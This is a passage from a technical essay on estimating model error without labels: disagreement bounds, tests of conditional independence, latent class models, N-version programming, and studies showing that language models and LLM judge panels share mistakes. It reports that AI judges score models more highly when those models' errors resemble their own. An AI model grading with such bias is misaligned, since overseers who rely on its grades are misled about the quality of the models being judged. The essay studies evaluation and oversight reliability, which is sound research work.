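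If $h$ always gave the true label, these disagreement rates would be the model's error rates, and the target error would equal the source error plus $\Delta$. The method assumes that the discrepancy for the true labels is no larger than the discrepancy for the worst critic. If the source error is 0.10 and the worst critic disagrees with the model on 5 percent of source items and 30 percent of target items, the target error is at most 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, plus an allowance for sampling error.

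The assumption is plausible because the method trains the critic to make a particular model look bad, whereas the true labels aren't chosen for that purpose. But it can fail, for example when the inputs have the same distribution on the source and the target but the labels are swapped on the target. Every critic's discrepancy is then zero, so the bound stays at 0.10 while the true error is 0.90. The bound is only "almost" provable for a second reason: training may not find the worst critic.

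### Results on natural shifts

Garg and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same networks. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the network's mean confidence on the target, after calibration on the source.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
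|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the rows for new kinds, the classes stay the same but contain varieties absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds in the dog class. Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its errors on new kinds were still large. Labels from other shifts helped only partly. When Garg and colleagues used shifts among familiar living things to correct a method based on changes in confidence, its error on new kinds fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still above the 10.2 points for thresholded confidence without any such correction.

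A 2026 comparison suggests that progress since then has been modest. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* tests estimators on 18 combinations of data and shift, using networks from different stages of training. Its method combines the network's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. It scores how well the network agrees with the combined prediction on each item and, as in Garg and colleagues' method, estimates the error as the share of items that score below a threshold chosen on the source. Its estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the best earlier method, and it was the most accurate on 6 of the 18 combinations. When SigLIP, another general-purpose model, replaced CLIP, the average rose to 7.32 points. An outside model can catch the network's confident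 mistakes, but if the same feature of an image misleads both models, the estimate will be too optimistic.

Researchers have tested these methods harder than the three-view method, using photographs, satellite images and reviews rather than data built to satisfy the methods' assumptions. But the three-view method has a theorem that covers any shift that preserves independence, while a good record on past benchmarks is weak evidence about a new kind of shift. Even on those benchmarks, an average error of 6.5 points is large for many decisions. For example, if a hospital will switch off a model whose error rate exceeds 10 percent, an estimate of 8 percent is not enough to justify leaving it on.

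## Can the independence assumption be tested without labels?

Unlabelled data can contradict the assumption that classifiers err independently given the label, but they can't confirm it. As with the Sargan–Hansen test, a check is possible only when there are more equations than unknowns. For $n$ binary classifiers, there are $2^n-1$ free frequencies of joint outputs and $2n+1$ unknowns: the prevalence and each classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

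| Classifiers | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Testable restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 50 |

The independence assumption has testable consequences when three classifiers choose among more than two classes. With three classes, for example, there are 26 free frequencies and only 20 unknowns.

### Impossible solutions

With three binary classifiers, the only sign that the independence assumption is wrong is an impossible solution. The product of the three covariances must be positive, so either none or two of them are negative. The sensitivities, specificities and prevalence must also lie between 0 and 1. When Platanios and colleagues assumed independence for NELL's classifiers, some of the estimated error rates fell outside the possible range.

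This check misses a lot of dependence. In the earlier example, classifier 1 had an error rate of 0.14. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 keep their error rates but agree on an extra 10 percent of the items in each class. Their covariance rises from 0.101 to 0.151, and the other averages stay the same. The formulas then give classifier 1 a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.88 and an error rate of 0.067. These values are all possible, but the error rate is less than half the true one. If the two classifiers agree on an extra 16 percent, the estimated sensitivity is 1.01, which is impossible. An extra 16 percent is the most their sensitivities allow, because classifier 1 is then right on every positive item that classifier 2 gets right.

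*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives such formulas for three medical tests. It calls them reasonable under conditional independence but says they "clearly have no basis when it fails".

### What four classifiers can reveal

Two of the six restrictions for four classifiers involve only covariances. Under independence, each covariance is $vJ_jJ_k$, where $v$ depends on the prevalence and $J_j$ is classifier $j$'s Youden index, so

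$$c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23}.$$

The other four restrictions involve averages of products of three or four deviations. If classifiers 1 and 2 share mistakes, $c_{12}$ is too large and $c_{12}c_{34}$ exceeds the other two products. But the same happens if classifiers 3 and 4 share mistakes, because $c_{34}$ is then too large.

The ambiguity can remain even when all the data are used. The table describes two populations, each with a prevalence of one half. Each classifier's sensitivity equals its specificity, and only one pair of classifiers shares mistakes.

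| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of classifiers 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Error rate of classifiers 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Classifiers 1 and 2 both wrong | 0.0796 | 0.0196 |
| Classifiers 3 and 4 both wrong | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In A, classifiers 1 and 2 are both wrong about twice as often as independent errors would imply. In B, classifiers 3 and 4 are the ones that share mistakes. All four classifiers call an item positive with probability

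$$\tfrac12(0.6796\times0.64 + 0.0796\times0.04) = 0.219$$

in A, and

$$\tfrac12(0.7396\times0.59 + 0.0196\times0.09) = 0.219$$

in B. The other 15 combinations of calls also have the same probabilities in both populations. The first covariance product is 0.0117 and the other two are 0.0081, so a large sample will lead the evaluator to reject independence. But no sample can show which pair is responsible, or whether classifier 1's error rate is 0.20 or 0.14. If both pairs share some mistakes, it could also be anything in between.

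*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports a similar problem in simulations. Medical statisticians use the term "latent class model" for a model in which a hidden class, such as infected or healthy, explains the test results. The researchers simulated four tests, two of which shared mistakes on diseased patients, and fitted a model that assumed independence. They used 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and dependence, with 1,000 data sets for each.

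The standard chi-square test compares the observed count of each combination of results with the count the model predicts. It detected the poor fit in 67.5 percent of the fitted models, and in only 50.7 percent of those with 500 patients. To find the pair responsible, analysts often compare each pair's observed correlation with the fitted one. This method flagged the dependent pair, tests 1 and 2, in 12.1 percent of cases and an independent pair, tests 3 and 4, in 64.9 percent.

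One of their examples shows why. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so every pair would agree on 82 percent of patients if their errors were independent. Shared mistakes raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87 percent. The fitted model nearly matches this, at 86 percent, by overestimating the accuracy of both tests. It then predicts only 79 percent agreement between tests 3 and 4, so their actual 82 percent looks too high.

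The method worked as intended in some cases where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but in those cases the estimated error rates were already close to correct. Okkaoglu and colleagues advise against using these tools alone to choose a model of the dependence. They simulated dependence between only one pair of tests, and only among diseased patients.

### A hidden cause that all the classifiers share

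A fifth classifier with independent errors would distinguish population A from population B. But if all the classifiers share a hidden cause of error, adding more may not help.

Suppose many classifiers judge whether product reviews are favourable based only on whether the wording is positive. In 10 percent of reviews the writer is sarcastic, so the wording is the opposite of the writer's opinion. Each classifier misreads the wording 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. It is therefore wrong about the opinion in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of reviews. Any two classifiers are both wrong in 9 percent of reviews, almost three times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

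The classifiers are independent given the wording, so their outputs satisfy every restriction exactly, whether there are four classifiers or a hundred. The evaluator gets a perfect fit and estimates an error rate of 0.10 for each classifier. That is the correct rate for detecting positive wording, but the evaluator wanted the rate for detecting favourable reviews. The true model has four hidden groups, one for each combination of wording and opinion, and it fits no better than the wrong model with two.

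### Different models with similar fit

An evaluator who rejects independence has to assume another model of the dependence between tests. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied medical tests using large-sample calculations, simulations and real data, and found that the wrong model can bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. When there are only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal the mistake. In a summary, the NIH, the US medical research agency, says that competing models are generally "nearly impossible to distinguish".

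Two of the competing models both explain why many patients test positive on everything, but they can imply different error rates. A random-effects model gives each patient a hidden score that affects all the tests and could represent disease severity. Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model assumes that every test is always right about some patients and that the tests err independently on the rest. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), citing earlier research in *Latent Class Analysis*, report that these two forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

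In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard fitted several models to the results of six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. One was their own mixed-membership model, in which a patient can belong partly to the diseased group and partly to the healthy one. The table includes two measures of misfit (lower means a closer fit) and the estimated sensitivity of two of the tests.

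| Model | Pearson misfit | Likelihood-ratio misfit | Sensitivity, Syva-DFA | Sensitivity, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 605 | 180 | 0.835 | 0.984 |
| Random effects | 49 | 42 | 0.747 | 0.935 |
| Finite mixture | 49 | 76 | 0.860 | 0.980 |
| Mixed membership | 43 | 61 | 0.870 | 0.985 |

The data clearly contradict independence. Among the other three models, the Pearson measure slightly favours mixed membership and the likelihood ratio favours random effects. The choice matters because the random-effects model implies that the Syva-DFA test misses 25 percent of infections, while the mixed-membership model implies that it misses only 13 percent.

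The correct model may not fit clearly better than a wrong one. Erosheva and Joutard also simulated 4,000 patients using a random-effects model in which all six tests had a true sensitivity of 0.90. The random-effects model estimated an average sensitivity of 0.938, and the finite mixture model estimated 0.876. Their log-likelihoods differed by only 1.5, so there was little reason to prefer either model based on fit.

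Albert and Dodd recommend reporting estimates from several models. This shows how much the answer depends on the model, but the true error rate can lie outside the reported range. In another of Erosheva and Joutard's simulations, where the true sensitivity was again 0.90, all four models gave estimates between 0.838 and 0.864.

### When latent class models work

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) compared the drawbacks of ignoring dependence with those of allowing for it. They simulated five tests on 500 people, half of them infected. Four of the tests were similar blood tests that could make the same mistakes, and the fifth was a bacterial culture that erred independently.

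When the blood tests shared mistakes on infected people, a model that assumed independence gave poor estimates for the culture test. Its 95 percent intervals contained the culture's true specificity in only 8.3 percent of the simulations, compared with 96.9 percent for a model that allowed for dependence among infected people. An evaluator could face the same problem. Shared mistakes between the other classifiers can make the deployed model's estimated error rate wrong, even if the deployed model errs independently.

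When the tests were actually independent, allowing for dependence between them among infected people reduced precision by at most 2 percent. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers doubt that it exists. But their model already had the correct form of dependence and grouped the right tests together, whereas an evaluator may not know which classifiers share mistakes or why.

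They also reanalysed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 patients in Thailand. All five tests were positive for 69 patients. The independence model predicted 49 such patients, and a model that allowed dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected people predicted 65. The estimated false-positive rate of one blood test was 13 percent under the first model and 24 percent under the second.

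These results don't justify abandoning latent class models altogether. In the simulations, assuming independence was still much better than treating the culture as a perfect reference, which gave intervals that never contained the true specificity of the blood tests.

Independence may also be reasonable in some applications. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* uses a latent class model to assess tests for a gene variant, and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. It argues that with more than three tests, researchers can add correlations to the model and see whether the fit improves. It also cites studies in which the independence assumption was reasonable or did little harm when false. Unlike many diseases, a gene variant doesn't vary in severity, which removes one common reason for tests to make the same mistakes. This supports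 assuming independence, even though the failure to detect correlations is only weak evidence for it because tests of fit often miss them.

### Alarms based on disagreement

An evaluator can use disagreement between models to detect that at least one falls below a standard, without assuming independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this to language models that grade other models' answers. The user sets a standard, such as being right on at least half of the items in each category. For every possible split of the items among the categories, the method works out how many correct verdicts each judge could have given. It raises an alarm if no split allows every judge to meet the standard.

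Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons, each between two chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the researchers who created the benchmark, judge whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are tied.

| | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The panel's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose each grader is right on at least 70 percent of the items in each category. GPT-4 chose B 10 times, so B can be better in at most 14 comparisons. The panel chose A 4 times and a tie 3 times, so A can be better in at most 5 comparisons and at most 4 can be ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must be right on less than 70 percent of the items in some category.

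Corrada-Emmanuel also reports an alarm at a standard of 50 percent, but the published counts do not support it. If the panel's verdicts were the answer key, the panel would be right every time. GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 comparisons where A is better, 10 of the 18 where B is better and all 3 ties, so both graders would meet the standard.

Neither of them did. According to the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 1 of the 4 comparisons where A was better, and the panel was right on only 1 of 7 ties. No one could have learned this from the two graders' verdicts alone.

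If the questions have correct answers, a valid alarm proves that at least one judge is less accurate than required, however strongly the judges' errors are correlated. It doesn't identify which judge, because that can depend on which answer key is correct. We can't conclude anything about accuracy from the absence of an alarm. Two copies of the same judge would never disagree, so they could be wrong on every item without causing an alarm.

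### Is independence more testable than covariate shift?

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that other assumptions could be easier to test than covariate shift. This is true of conditional independence in a limited sense. Unlabelled target data can never contradict covariate shift. But if four classifiers share enough mistakes, they will usually violate at least one of the six restrictions, and a large unlabelled sample can reveal the violation.

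But an evaluator needs to know that the assumption is true, or close enough to true for the estimate to be useful. One reviewer of Steinhardt and Liang's paper wrote that in practice "we will never know that 3-view assumption holds". Another liked the result but also saw no clear way to verify the assumption. The example with sarcastic reviews supports both reviewers, because even unlimited unlabelled data from a hundred classifiers would not expose the mistake in that case.

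Evidence about the amount of dependence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues point out that a limit on it cannot be derived from the outputs of three language-model judges, and suggest taking the limit from human labels or from experiments that alter the items, or choosing a range in advance. If labelled source data are available, an evaluator can directly measure how often the classifiers make the same mistakes within each class. This measurement applies to the target only if the shift has not changed which mistakes the classifiers share. The covariate shift assumption cannot be checked on source data alone, because it is a claim about how the source and target distributions are related.

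## Which of these assumptions do neural networks break?

Neural networks can break every assumption behind the three-view and three-classifier methods. Only some of these failures are detectable in unlabelled data.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Do unlabelled data reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an input are independent given the label | The parts share lighting, style or a subclass | Sometimes |
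| The loss adds up across the parts | The network mixes the parts before its output | No, but the network's design does |
| Classifiers are better than chance | A misleading feature reverses under shift | Not if it reverses for all of them |
| Full rank | Two classes become indistinguishable | Usually |
| A small, fixed set of labels | The output is open-ended | No, but the task does |
| Networks err independently given the label | The same items mislead all of them | Sometimes |

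Dell and Rambachan's (2026) review of AI measurement in economics, *The Measurement Revolution?*, points out that without a random labelled sample, credibility depends on assumptions about how models behave across settings. It adds that evidence on how models err can test some of those assumptions.

### Parts of one input

Different parts of an image or a text usually share more than the label. Patches of a photograph share a camera and lighting, and the sentences of a review share an author and a topic.

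Suppose three classifiers each see one part of every photograph, and half of the photographs in each class are dark. Each classifier is right on 95 percent of bright photographs and 65 percent of dark ones, and their errors are independent among photographs of the same class and brightness. Each classifier's overall error rate is 20 percent, so if errors were independent within each class, two classifiers would both be wrong on 4 percent of photographs. Instead, they are both wrong on (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 6.25 percent, because both make more mistakes on dark photographs.

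If every source photograph was bright, this dependence would appear only on the target, and the labelled source data would not reveal it.

The independence assumption is easier to defend when the parts are different kinds of evidence, as with NELL's classifiers, than when they are pieces of one image, but it did not hold even for NELL.

### A loss that adds up across the parts

Steinhardt and Liang need the loss to have a particular form, and log loss has that form only if the network scores each part of the input separately and adds the scores. Most networks don't work this way. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer combines information from different words, so the final scores depend on all parts of the text together.

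Networks mix the parts because many tasks require it. Suppose a review begins with "It was" or "It was not" and ends with "good" or "bad". Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores that the two beginnings add in favour of a positive label, and $c$ and $d$ the scores for the two endings. To classify all four reviews correctly, an additive model needs

$$a+c>0,\qquad b+d>0,\qquad a+d<0,\qquad b+c<0.$$

The first two conditions make $a+b+c+d$ positive and the last two make it negative, so no additive model can satisfy all of them. The two parts also violate conditional independence, because among favourable reviews "not" always comes with "bad".

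An evaluator could train a new model that has the additive form, but would then estimate the new model's risk instead of the deployed model's. With 0/1 loss, the evaluator can avoid this by using the deployed network as one of three classifiers, but the three must err independently given the label.

### Better than chance

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose most pneumonia patients at one hospital were X-rayed with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. A network may learn to predict pneumonia from the mark. If another hospital uses the portable machine mainly for patients without pneumonia, the network's error rate could rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

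Unlabelled data may not reveal the reversal. If three networks relied on the mark and now each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.2, an evaluator who assumes they are better than chance will choose the wrong one of the two solutions and estimate an error rate of 0.2 instead of 0.8. If only one network had relied on the mark, its negative covariances with the other two would reveal the reversal, but networks trained on the same data may well learn the same shortcut.

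On some questions, language models all do worse than chance. Of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, so models can agree strongly even when their accuracy is zero. But we can identify these questions only after grading, so they don't show that any natural target consists mostly of such questions.

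### Full rank

Fog can make buses and trucks look alike. If a network gives both classes the same average scores in fog, the smallest singular value $\lambda$ falls to zero and the equations can't separate the two classes. The amount of data needed becomes impractical well before $\lambda$ reaches zero. If $\lambda$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the sample size in Steinhardt and Liang's proof grows by a factor of at least 46,000.

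An evaluator can often detect this failure because the table of the views' joint outputs also becomes nearly degenerate. With two classes, the covariances shrink towards zero.

A strong preference for one answer has a similar effect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 language models whether individual claims were true, and the models tended to answer yes. In one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two models in a typical pair accepted, on average, about 59 percent of the false claims. A model that accepts 59 percent of the false claims has a Youden index of at most 0.41, even if it accepts every true one.

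### A small set of labels

The equations need the same small set of labels for every item. A language model that writes summaries or computer programs has no such set, but an evaluator can create one by asking other models to judge whether each output is correct. The labels are then "correct" and "incorrect", and the method estimates the judges' error rates.

Multiple-choice questions share a small set of answer letters, but option A means something different in each question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that these questions have no coherent classes, because anyone can reorder the options. A confusion matrix for the letters A to D would partly measure a model's bias toward particular letters.

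Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill explains. The largest pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. It followed the answer letters when Ali rotated the options, so it reflected a preference for particular letters.

Removing the answer options from a test can expose more shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked the same graduate-level science questions with and without options. Without them, there were 12.7 percent of questions that every model got wrong, and Chen attributes the shared failures to the format of the task. When many models choose from a few options, at least one will often guess correctly. A panel of five language models graded the open answers, so the 12.7 percent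 figure depends partly on judges that may also share errors.

### Programs written independently

Decades ago, software engineers studied independence between computer programs, a problem similar to independence between classifiers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

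Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

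Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes at the hard points of a problem, such as boundary conditions. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

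Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical explanation. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Even if programmers work entirely separately, two of their programs both fail with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{var}(\theta).$$

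The rate at which two programs both fail equals the independent rate, $(E[\theta])^2$, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail with probability 0.02 on 90 percent of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10 percent. The average failure rate is 0.068, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.46 percent of inputs. They actually both fail on 2.5 percent, more than five times as many.

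The same argument applies to classifiers within each class. They err independently given the label only if all items with that label are equally hard, or if different items are hard for different classifiers. Suppose a second group of programmers struggles with a different 10 percent of inputs. Two programs, one from each group, would then both fail on only 0.23 percent of inputs, half the rate expected if their failures were independent. Developing programs separately is not enough to make them fail on different inputs in this way.

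Testing for independence is also difficult when programs rarely fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software this reliable.

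Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the method by making it easy to write many versions of a program.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

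| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected from guessing. This measure reflects which mistakes the models make, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. One tempting wrong option can produce a high rate of agreement.

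Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and used human ratings as the correct answers. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. Each model's error is its rating minus the human rating, so a mistake in the human rating shifts every model's error by the same amount.

More accurate models made more similar errors in all three datasets. On Helm, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more shared wrong answers, while coming from the same company was associated with only 2.2 points more. The link with accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, on HuggingFace, for architecture and size.

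Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of questions, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of them. If the observed figure is 91 percent, their errors overlap by half as much as possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82} = 0.5.$$

Goel and colleagues' own version, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one.

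They also found that when nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. The relation remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67 percent, even though on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model was right on 41 percent of questions and the Llama model on 51 percent.

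These studies mix items with different true labels, whereas conditional independence concerns items with the same label. Gorbett and colleagues tested it more directly by measuring the correlation of errors among false claims only. For each model, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Across 498 combinations of two models and a dataset, the probes' errors were positively correlated in every case with one type of probe and in 89 percent of cases with another. The average correlation was 0.28 for the first type of probe and 0.25 for the models' own answers, so using internal activations did not make the errors more independent.

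Correlations between pairs can understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would be wrong on 2.3 percent. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, and a few errors in the answer key would affect it.

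Models also share errors in numerical predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, which it compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, an unexpected outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would remain even if the forecasters had nothing in common.

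### Nine judges, two effective votes

Evaluators often have several language models judge the same items and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the judges on such a panel are from one another, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They worked on 1,000 items from each of three collections of language questions. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. One hundred people had answered each item, and Kohli used the majority's answer as the truth.

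Kohli summarised the dependence with a formula from survey sampling. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

A panel of nine judges has nine effective votes if the judges are independent and only one if they are identical. On MNLI, the judges' average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges at the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

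| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The predictions come from simulations in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently of the others, given the correct answer and the item's difficulty. On MNLI, the real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where the predicted number was fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with a prediction of about 0.02 percent. Weighting the judges' votes helped little, and Dawid and Skene's method reduced accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 percent.

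The dependence also appeared within each class, where the three-classifier method needs independence. The panel had 1.90 effective votes on items where the first sentence implies the second, 1.85 on contradictions and 2.40 on the rest.

Item difficulty explained little of the gap. When Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much the 100 people disagreed, difficulty accounted for 6.8 percent of the gap with three groups and 13.5 percent with ten. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because their $\theta$ would measure how often models fail on an item, not how much people disagree about it, and most models can fail on an item that people find easy.

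The study's main limitation is that it treats the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. Many items are ambiguous, so the majority answer may be only the most popular of several reasonable readings. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35 percent of people had given the panel's answer.

A flawed reference can by itself make judges' errors look strongly correlated. Suppose judges answer yes-or-no questions and are independently wrong 10 percent of the time, but the reference is wrong on 25 percent of the items. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 30 percent of items, and any two judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.57.

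Two of Kohli's checks suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance, the panel had 1.99 effective votes, although its accuracy was 92.7 percent. But judges chose from a short list in all of these tasks, so the results may not apply to grading essays or reviewing code.

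### What causes the shared errors?

Researchers have tested some possible causes, but mostly by comparing existing models, not by changing one cause at a time.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Same company | Shared wrong answers rise by 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm (Kim and colleagues) |
| Architecture | Sharing one adds 7.6 points on HuggingFace (Kim and colleagues) |
| Instruction tuning | Similarity rises faster with accuracy in tuned models (Goel and colleagues) |
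| Prompt wording | Almost no effect on effective votes (Kohli) |
| Difficulty for people | Explains 7 to 14 percent of the accuracy gap on MNLI (Kohli) |
| Shared training data | No direct test in these studies |
| Distillation | No direct test in these studies |

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and developers may use similar examples for it. Goel and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.04 between the untuned versions of Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, and 0.17 between the tuned versions. A tuned Falcon3 with a different architecture, Mamba, had a similarity of only 0.07 with Llama. Goel and colleagues still think a new architecture may not be enough to make models' errors diverse, and that training data and tuning may matter more.

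Shared training data are a plausible cause of correlated errors because developers collect much of their text from the same public sources. Gorbett and colleagues tested only a narrow version of this idea, by training the two probes in each pair on different examples. This lowered the error correlation by 0.043 for one type of probe and had almost no effect on the other. The underlying language models stayed the same, so the test did not measure the effect of their training text.

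Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so the first could copy the second's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce this problem, so their results don't measure the effect of distillation. The restriction may not remove that effect completely, since one developer can train on the outputs of another's model.

Some evidence suggests that models share shortcuts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists memorised rules of thumb and a preference for certain option positions among the reasons models can agree on wrong answers. In Kohli's study, judges wrongly chose "contradiction" on 51 percent of the items that all of them missed, although it was the correct answer to only 16.5 percent of all items. Label position can't explain this, because reversing the order of the labels in the prompt left the number of effective votes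 almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that number from 2.18 to 1.94.

Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for 15 models that gave rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjustments for extreme items and the size of the correct answer. Removing the 5.5 percent of items flagged as possible errors in the key changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3 percent.

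### Does a more diverse panel help?

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families with one type of probe, and 0.42 and 0.35 with the other. When they compared only models of similar size, these differences were no longer statistically clear. Chen also found slightly lower correlations across families, for example 0.46 compared with 0.53 on a mixture of benchmarks.

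A correlation of 0.26 is still far from independence, and it may not reduce the number of shared errors much. Two models both accept a false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

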